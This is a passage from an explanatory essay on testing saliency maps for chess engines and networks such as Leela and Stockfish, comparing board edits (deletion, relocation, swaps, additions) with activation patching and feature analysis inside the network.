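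Another reply to the objection is that an altered chess position usually still has a correct answer. In the back-rank position, deleting any piece except a king leaves a legal position. Tablebases, databases of perfectly solved endgames, cover positions with up to seven pieces, so they give the true result after any legal deletion, move or swap here. An experimenter can therefore check whether the engine evaluated the altered board correctly. Deletion is still usable despite the objection, but we need to know what else it changed.

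### Lost material

Deleting the h7 pawn lets Black's king escape but also leaves Black with one pawn fewer. Moving the pawn to h6 lets the king escape without changing the material. If the evaluation depended only on the pawn count, White's winning percentage on the Lichess curve would fall from 100% to 32% after the deletion and to 25% after the move. The seven-point difference comes from the missing pawn.

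The distortion is much larger for a rook. The previous section proposed measuring the chosen move's lead over the best alternative. Re8 is mate, while any other move leaves White three pawns down, so the lead is 75 points. If we delete Black's rook on a2, Re8 is still mate, but the other moves now leave White two pawns up, and the lead falls to 32 points. A five-point threshold would therefore confirm the rook as important to the move, although it plays no part in the mate. Moving the rook to a3 would leave the material balance unchanged, and the lead would hardly change.

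Monroe and Chalmers created the same problem by deleting the b2 pawn. Moving the pawn to a harmless square would have avoided the problem.

Extra material doesn't always affect the result. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero-style players, lists variations of a locked position known as the Penrose position. One variation has an extra black rook but is still a draw. The paper comments that this version seems easier for Stockfish to understand. An engine's evaluation can therefore change because the new position is easier or harder to evaluate, even when the added piece doesn't change the result.

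### Opened lines and illegal positions

Removing a piece also opens the lines that run through its square. Suppose White has a second rook on f1. Deleting the f7 pawn lets this rook attack f7 along the open file, so Black's king can't go there and Re8 is still mate. Moving the pawn to f6 instead keeps the file blocked, and the king escapes to f7. The pawn fails the deletion test but passes the relocation test because, once it is deleted, the second rook keeps the king off f7 in its place.

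Now suppose White has a bishop on c4 instead of the second rook. Deleting the f7 pawn would leave Black's king in check on White's turn, which is illegal. Puri and colleagues skip such removals, so the pawn would get no score, while Spinnato's program would give the turn to Black. Moving the pawn to f6 is illegal for the same reason. Replacing the pawn with a black knight keeps the diagonal closed, and Re8 is still mate.

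### Legal but unfamiliar positions

Removing a piece can leave a position that is legal but unlike those the network was trained on. If the network's output then changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar board rather than the missing piece. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of tests for explanations, lists this as a criticism of deletion tests in general.

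In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves without search. They excluded from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones.

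| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| White has 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always chose legal moves, but its choices matched Stockfish's much less often. Part of the drop comes from positions with several good moves, where a different choice isn't necessarily a mistake. On puzzles with unfamiliar material, where usually only one move works, the match rate was 67.7%, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles.

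None of these boards came from deleting a piece, so the figures give only a rough idea of the risk. Removing the f7 pawn from the back-rank position leaves an ordinary rook ending, which is much less strange than a board with 15 knights. Deleting a queen in the opening is more worrying because it leaves one side a queen down without compensation, which is rare in games between strong players.

### Retraining and realistic replacements

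Outside chess, one remedy is to retrain the model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter removes the highest-scoring features from the data, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. The model has now been trained on altered inputs, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing features carried information. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes the argument of Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR, that without retraining one can't tell whether performance fell because the features mattered or because the inputs had become unusual.

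*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to the original model. A retrained copy of Leela might find another way to recognise back-rank mates. It might also learn from the deletions themselves. If the map selected the f7, g7 and h7 pawns for deletion only in positions with a back-rank mate, the new network would learn to treat their absence as a sign of mate. Its accuracy would stay high, and the test would wrongly suggest that the pawns didn't matter. Training on randomly hidden pieces avoids this problem, but it also produces a different model from the one being explained.

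Another remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. The 2022 review describes one method that fills in deleted features with an image generator and another that takes values from the original data. In chess, this can defeat the test, because the piece most often found on f7 in front of a castled king is a pawn. A program that filled the square realistically would usually put the pawn back, and the test would show no effect.

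Studies of Leela's network instead use hand-written rules to make small edits to the board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* makes minimal changes that keep the position valid but alter the best move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* explains that the edits have to be small because a very different board would change activity throughout the network, and the comparison would not isolate looking ahead. Each edit is meant to matter to a player who calculates but to have little effect on simple rules of thumb. This is a good standard for board tests too, but edits chosen because they change the best move can't show how often a marked piece matters.

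### Swapping the pawns for other pieces

Deleting any one of the three pawns in the back-rank position gives the same result. Replacing them with other black pieces shows that their functions differ.

| Black piece in place of the pawn | On f7 | On g7 | On h7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | King escapes | King escapes | King escapes |
| Knight | Still mate | Knight captures on e8 | Knight blocks on f8 |
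| Bishop | Bishop captures on e8 | Bishop blocks on f8 | Still mate |
| Rook | Rook blocks on f8 | White is in check, so Re8 is illegal | Still mate |
| Queen | Queen captures on e8 | White is in check, so Re8 is illegal | Still mate |

On f7, a knight preserves the mate and a bishop prevents it. On h7 the results are reversed. Knights and bishops are worth about the same, so material can't explain either difference. On g7, no other piece works.

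Comparing a knight with a bishop is better than comparing either with the pawn, because a pawn is worth less than any other piece. Swapping the f7 pawn for a knight gives Black about two extra pawns' worth of material. A swap for a stronger piece will usually favour its owner, whatever the original piece was doing. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated a test that replaces pieces with better ones, such as a rook with a queen, and checks that Stockfish's evaluation doesn't get worse. They found very few violations, which is reassuring about Stockfish but means that a higher evaluation after an upgrade is weak evidence about the original piece's role.

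### Moving a piece

Relocating a piece keeps the material the same, but the result depends heavily on the new square. The rook on a2 could go to any of 57 empty squares if we ignore how rooks move. Re8 would still be mate with the rook on 35 of them, but not on the other 22. For example, on a8 the rook could capture White's rook, on a1 it would pin that rook to the king, and on g3 it would give check.

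An experimenter who picked the square by hand could therefore get either result. It would be fairer to choose the square at random, or to try every square and report the proportion that change the outcome. Even then, the 22 failures show only what a rook could do from other squares. To test the rook's role on a2, the experimenter should put it on squares where it has no new effect on the move, such as a3.

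### Adding a piece to test an empty square

Puri and colleagues suggest adding a piece to test an empty square, since there is nothing on it to delete. In the back-rank position, a new black pawn could stand on 44 squares, and it would spoil the mate on eight of them. On e2 to e7 it would block White's rook, and on f2 or h2 it would give check. The squares that spoil the mate are therefore the rook's path and only two others. A pawn can't be used to test f8 because pawns can't stand there, but a black knight on f8 would shield the king.

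A black bishop on b5 would spoil the mate in another way, by guarding e8. This shows that the absence of a bishop on b5 mattered, but adding a black bishop to any of 20 of the 57 empty squares would prevent the mate, for reasons that include blocking the file and giving check. Adding the bishop on b3 is a useful comparison because the extra material is the same, but the bishop can't reach e8 or f8 from there, so Re8 is still mate. The different results with the bishop on b5 and b3 are good evidence that the mate needs e8 to be unguarded.

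Adding a piece has two practical drawbacks. An eighth piece puts the back-rank position outside the tablebases, although the rules still determine whether Re8 is mate. In a full position, a third knight or second queen creates the kind of unfamiliar board that Mészáros and colleagues tested.

| Change | What it keeps the same | What a changed output can show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | All the other pieces | Something about the piece mattered, possibly only its material value |
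| Relocation | The material | The piece's old square or its new one mattered |
| Swap for a piece of similar value | Roughly the material, and which squares are occupied | The way the piece moves mattered |
| Addition | All the existing pieces | A square had to be empty or unguarded |

Using more than one kind of change to the board is worth the extra work. *BASED-XAI* similarly criticises an earlier study, outside chess, for using one kind of perturbation in all its experiments.

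### Why an engine and its network can disagree

Suppose we swap the f7 pawn for a knight, and Leela's network lowers its probability for Re8 from 90% to 20%. The kind of piece on f7 affects the network's policy but not the full engine's move. The engine plays Re8 in both positions because it only needs to try the move once to find that it ends the game.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose we move the h7 pawn to h6, and the network still gives Re8 a probability of 80% because the position looks much the same. The search finds that the king can escape to h7 and rejects Re8. Moving the pawn therefore changes the engine's choice of move but has little effect on the network's output.

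A test on the network and a test on the engine can both be correct, but they are about different systems. A test on the network alone can't refute a map of the engine's choice, so the fair check for a SARFA map of Stockfish is to search the changed board with the same settings. A gradient map calls for a single pass of the changed board through the network, because a test on the engine can't show what the network has learned.

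Search also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar positions. It can correct the network when a line ends in checkmate, but a pawn deleted before the search starts is missing from every position the search reaches. If the network misjudges such positions in general, the error can affect every line.

### How large an effect has to be

Even with a fair change, a small effect may be noise. The table shows how often Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move differed by more than a given amount in the test by Fluri and colleagues. The original scale runs from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.1 is five percentage points of expected score.

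| Search nodes | Over 2.5 points | Over 5 points | Over 12.5 points | Over 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

If we accept one false alarm in 20 cases, the threshold should be between 2.5 and 5 points for a 400-node search, and between 12.5 and 25 points for the network with almost no search. The five-point threshold from the previous section is therefore reasonable for the 400-node search but much too low for the network with almost no search. These figures come from positions in master games, so the noise on altered boards could be greater.

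Measuring noise is harder with Stockfish. Martin and colleagues found that it gives identical results every time when it runs on a single thread, so repeating the search on an unchanged position isn't enough. A better check is to swap the colours and flip the board, which should change only the sign of the evaluation. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave +0.66 at a depth of 20 plies (single moves by one side), but −2.17 for the flipped version. The two evaluations had agreed closely from depth 12 to 19, and they agreed again from depth 25 to 30.

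Martin and colleagues traced many of these differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Flipping the board changes the order, so alpha-beta search prunes different lines. When they forced the same order on both boards at depth 10, 95% of the differences in random positions disappeared, as did 64% of those in positions from Lichess games. At depth 20, the same fix removed only 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% in Lichess positions. Deleting or moving a piece also changes the list of legal moves, so an irrelevant edit can shift the evaluation.

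Most of these shifts are small. At depth 20, the median difference for Lichess positions was 0.06, apparently in pawns. But in about 0.4% of those positions, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the other. For random positions, this happened more than 3% of the time. Heavily edited boards may behave more like the random positions, so a single large change in evaluation is weak evidence until a deeper search confirms it.

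More search usually reduces the differences between evaluations of equivalent boards. Fluri and colleagues also ran their rotation and reflection test on Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. The evaluations differed by more than 2.5 points in 25.9% of cases when the search used 81,000 nodes, but in only 3.7% when it used about 4.1 million. Martin and colleagues searched 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and the differences eventually disappeared in every one. The depth this took varied, so no single depth is safe for every position.

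*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates as equal, records the evaluation at depths 12, 16, 20, 25 and 28, and accepts the result only if the last three agree to within 50 centipawns. Mixing odd and even depths matters because engine scores can swing between the two. The same rule would work for testing maps if it were applied to both the original and the altered board. Effects smaller than about 50 centipawns, or five percentage points in an equal position, would still be doubtful.

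## What changes inside the network show that board maps miss

Even a fair board test reveals little about how a network gets from the position to its move, because two networks could respond the same way when the f7 pawn is removed and still calculate the move differently. To study the steps in between, researchers keep the position fixed and change the network's internal activity.

Leela's transformers suit this work because they keep a separate internal state for every square. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examines a network in which each state is a list of 768 numbers, and each of 15 layers updates all 64 lists. Within a layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and then a feed-forward part processes each square separately. The network scores a move using only the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands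 on.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching copies internal activity from a run on one position into a run on another. To test one square at one layer, the researcher:

1. runs the network on the original position
2. runs it on an altered position, in which the original best move no longer works
3. runs it on the original position again, but replaces that square's state at that layer with the one from the altered run
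4. lets the remaining layers finish and records the fall in the log odds of the best move

The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A large fall in the log odds means that the square's state held information that differed between the two positions and affected the move. Testing 64 squares at each of 15 layers gives 960 results per position, which resemble 15 saliency maps, one per layer.

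### The squares of future moves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a much smaller Leela network did not. This made it unlikely that simple patterns were enough to solve them. The best line in each puzzle is at least three moves long, counting both players' moves. For each puzzle, they chose a small change to the board that spoiled the solution for the large network but hardly affected the small one.

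In the main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with mate. The altered position differs on h6, so patching that square has the largest effect in early layers, as expected. In middle layers, the largest effect comes from patching h4, where the rook will give mate two moves later. In late layers, it comes from patching g6, where the knight is about to move.

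The same pattern holds across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the 61 squares that were neither the changed square nor the landing square of the first or third move. That effect averaged 0.55, even though choosing the largest each time raises the average.

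The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry this information. Each head has 4,096 links, one for every pair of squares, and a link can be cut by setting it to zero. One head, L12H12, often links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Other heads follow the movement of one type of piece. Out of 360 heads, the researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

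| Links cut | Effect on the correct move |
|---|---|
| L12H12: the one link from the third move's landing square to the first's | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| L12H12: all 4,095 other links | Much smaller |
| Links out of the third move's landing square, in heads for the type of piece that moves there | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |
| The same links, in heads for other types of piece | Small |

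The second row is a particularly good control because cutting 4,095 links disturbs the head far more than cutting one does. The last two rows cover only puzzles with lines longer than three moves.

These researchers cut the links instead of just looking at them. This matters because Monroe and Chalmers found that the heads in a similar network keep their pattern in almost every position, even when the piece whose movement they follow is off the board. A picture of a knight head's links could therefore show knight moves in a position without knights.

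Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from the internal states of Leela's network. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the evidence that Leela's network uses it comes from the patching and link-cutting experiments.

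The results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, because these puzzles are unusually hard. They also favour tactics in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This happens in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the remaining 17%, the effects were weaker, and cutting L12H12's other links did more damage than cutting the one that seemed special.

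### Why a map of pieces can't mark them

In the rook example, h4 is empty, so SARFA and Shapley values can't score it. They could correctly mark the rook on d4, because there is no mate without it, but that mark wouldn't show that the rook matters because of what it can do on h4.

Plain gradients give scores to empty squares, but those scores describe how the output responds to a piece appearing in the input. A board test has the same limit. Putting a White pawn on h4 would stop the rook from landing there, which would show that the plan needs the square to be free, but not that the network's tenth layer stores information about the plan at h4.

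A deletion map and a patching map can mark different squares for the same tactic. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz patched the squares from which future moves start and found negligible effects, although the pieces on those squares carry out the plan. The method may partly explain this. If the rook stands on d4 in both the original and the altered position, the input for d4 is identical, so copying its state at the input changes nothing. A small patching effect is therefore weak evidence that a piece doesn't matter.

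### Longer lines and second choices

Cruz extended the patching experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, using the same puzzles and about 2,200 longer ones. The effect of patching the fifth move's square depended on the pattern of captures. It was strong when the opponent's previous move had landed on the third move's square, and almost absent when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. A probe found the seventh move's square more often than a probe of a random network did, but its accuracy was low.

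The attention heads were similarly specialized. L12H12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 was more active in longer lines that don't. Calling L12H12 the network's look-ahead mechanism would therefore overstate its role.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square where the second line's third move lands often made the network more likely to choose the first line. This suggests that the network's choice depends partly on the later consequences of a move it may not play. Maps of the chosen move can hide this. A square that supports the alternative counts against the chosen move, and some maps, such as Grad-CAM's, leave such squares blank.

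The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution, and Cruz accepts that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The practical point for maps would hold under either explanation, since the information about future squares still affects the move.

### Solutions that the last layer overrides

A map of the final move can also miss a solution that an earlier layer ranked first. Sandmann and colleagues measured how the network ranks moves at each layer by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing that layer's states directly to the policy output. They found 8,648 puzzles, mentioned in the first section, whose solution ranks first at a middle layer but not at the end.

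In one of them, White can sacrifice the queen on c8 to force a back-rank mate. The table shows the probabilities of that move and of the network's final choice, a losing capture on a7. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Layer | Queen takes c8 (forces mate) | Queen takes a7 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 7% |
| 12 | 62% | 12% |
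| 13 | 54% | 23% |
| Final | 29% | 64% |

An accurate map of the final choice would mark the pieces that make the capture on a7 attractive, and deleting those pieces might well confirm the map. The map would not show that the mating move had led from layer 3 to layer 13. One could draw a second map for that move, the capture on c8, but only after suspecting that it mattered. Its final 29% is a hint here, but in another of the paper's examples the correct move ends at 5.8%.

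A middle layer might also pick the right move by luck. Its policy plays weakly, with a rating of about 1030 at layer 8 compared with 2268 for the full network. A puzzle enters the collection if any layer picks the right move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares.

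They also cut L12H12's special link in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the solution still led at the second-to-last layer. The solution lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other links. Cutting the corresponding link in a second head, L13H3, at the same time raised the figure to 44.4%. The two heads partly back each other up, so changing one component at a time can understate its importance, just as removing one piece at a time can when two pieces guard the same square.

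The paper attributes the override to a preference for safe play. Most of the rejected solutions are sacrifices, and the network usually replaces them with quiet moves. When the researchers shifted the internal states at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

That is good evidence that caution contributes, but 71.7% probably overstates its role. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover earlier solutions. It seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. With the shift, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 it had previously solved.

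The causal experiments cover one network, although the researchers found overridden solutions in several others.

### Breaking the network into features

Patching a whole square shows where information is but not what the information is. Lin and colleagues tried to identify it by approximating every attention and feed-forward layer of a newer Leela network, BT4, with a simpler stand-in. Each stand-in has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. They name a feature by looking at the positions that activate it most, then check the name against a rule. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. One for squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate matched its rule in 67% of its activations and was active on only 10% of the squares that fit the rule, so some of the names are rough.

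Monroe and colleagues found similar features in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Many correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and respond most strongly on the squares involved. Mapping these features could be more informative than giving each square a single score. However, a strong response shows that a tactic is present, not that the move depends on it.

Lin and colleagues therefore switched features off and measured the effect on the network's moves. Their main example is the position from the first section in which the network prefers a pawn capture on g7 to mate with the queen on h7. White's pawn on g2 seems irrelevant to the mate, but it has a very large effect on which move the network chooses.

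| Change | Queen takes h7 (mate) | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| Switch off the pawn feature on g2 | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

The agreement between the last two rows is not very surprising, because the pawn feature is in the network's first layer and detects a pawn on g2. Switching it off is therefore close to deleting the pawn. A deletion map would have marked the pawn just as clearly.

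The paper goes further than a map could by proposing that the pawn makes the network treat White's queen and king as safe and therefore play conservatively. Switching off the pawn feature weakens a later feature that seems to register whether the queen is protected. But directly suppressing that later feature raised the probability of the mate by only 3.62%, while removing the pawn more than tripled it. In another test, the researchers copied a feature for threats against the king from g2 to g7. This lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%, compared with 0.26% when the pawn was gone. Most of the pawn's influence must travel through pathways that these tests didn't isolate.

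The same method gives independent support for the look-ahead results, which came from a different network and a different technique. This support comes from a single position, the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6. There, BT4 has a group of active rook-attack features on the empty square h4, and other features carry information from h4 back to g6.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of a network's two most likely moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of the combined set. Different moves therefore rely mostly on different internal calculations. A map of the whole policy would mix these calculations, which is a reason to draw a separate map for each move.

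The stand-ins reproduce over 60% of the variation in each layer's output and are least accurate for attention in the middle layers, so a feature analysis can miss part of the calculation.

### The same move by a different route

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports an experiment that combined changes to the board with changes inside the network, a version of Maia-3 with eight layers and 16 attention heads per layer. The user sets the rating this network imitates, so its style of play can change while its weights stay the same.

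Litman took 368 positions in which the network's first choice, at every rating from 700 to 2500, was a knight move attacking the king and queen together. Litman then removed each head in turn to measure how much it contributed to that move. As the rating rose, the average layer, weighted by the size of each head's contribution, moved 0.88 layers deeper. The contributions shifted to other heads even though the board, the weights and the chosen move stayed the same, so a test that records only the chosen move could not detect the change.

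The board edits helped show what the deeper heads were responding to. Litman moved the enemy king to a nearby safe square, so the same knight move attacked only the queen. Across a slightly larger set of positions, the shift fell from 0.86 layers to 0.34. When the knight move still gave check but didn't attack the queen, the shift was 0.40. The study didn't draw saliency maps, but it shows how a board edit can specify the idea being tested while a change inside the network locates where that idea is calculated.

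### What patching leaves open

Changing values inside a network can create unfamiliar internal states, just as changing the board can create unfamiliar positions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often push a network into states it wouldn't reach by itself. For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, and its natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from zero and outside the natural range.

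A strange internal state may be harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but it is a serious problem if it activates a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a route can still produce the expected output, and that nobody knows a real network's true mechanism to compare it with.

This objection applies more to some chess experiments than to others. When Jenner and colleagues patch a square, they use a state that the network actually produced for that square, so only its combination with 63 squares from another position is unusual. Lin and colleagues sometimes subtract a feature's contribution twice, which reverses it instead of removing it. Cutting the links that carry a bishop's control of h7 lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%, while subtracting the bishop features twice lowered it to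 0.7%. The first result better indicates how much the bishop information normally contributes.

The choice of altered position also limits the results. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, they found a suitable alteration for 20,670. They then excluded puzzles in which the squares they wanted to compare overlapped, which left 12,080. The averages therefore cover about half of the original set, which was already unusual.

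Someone who only wants to know which piece mattered may not need experiments inside the network. If deleting a pawn changes the engine's move, that result holds whatever happened inside the network. The internal experiments also leave out the search. With enough search, Leela finds the solutions that its last layer overrides, so an explanation of the network's mistake may concern a move the engine would never play. Internal evidence is necessary for claims about how the network works, or for correcting a weakness such as its excessive caution.

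No published study appears to have compared a saliency map with activation patching on the same chess positions. The closest is Lin and colleagues' test of the g2 pawn, which compares one deletion with one internal change. Jenner and colleagues' puzzles and code are public, so researchers could run a larger comparison. They could delete each piece, record the fall in the log odds of the network's first move, and check whether the highest-scoring pieces include the one that makes the third move. The map would mark that piece's current square, while patching would mark the square where it lands, so researchers would have to match pieces to their future squares before concluding that the two methods disagree.
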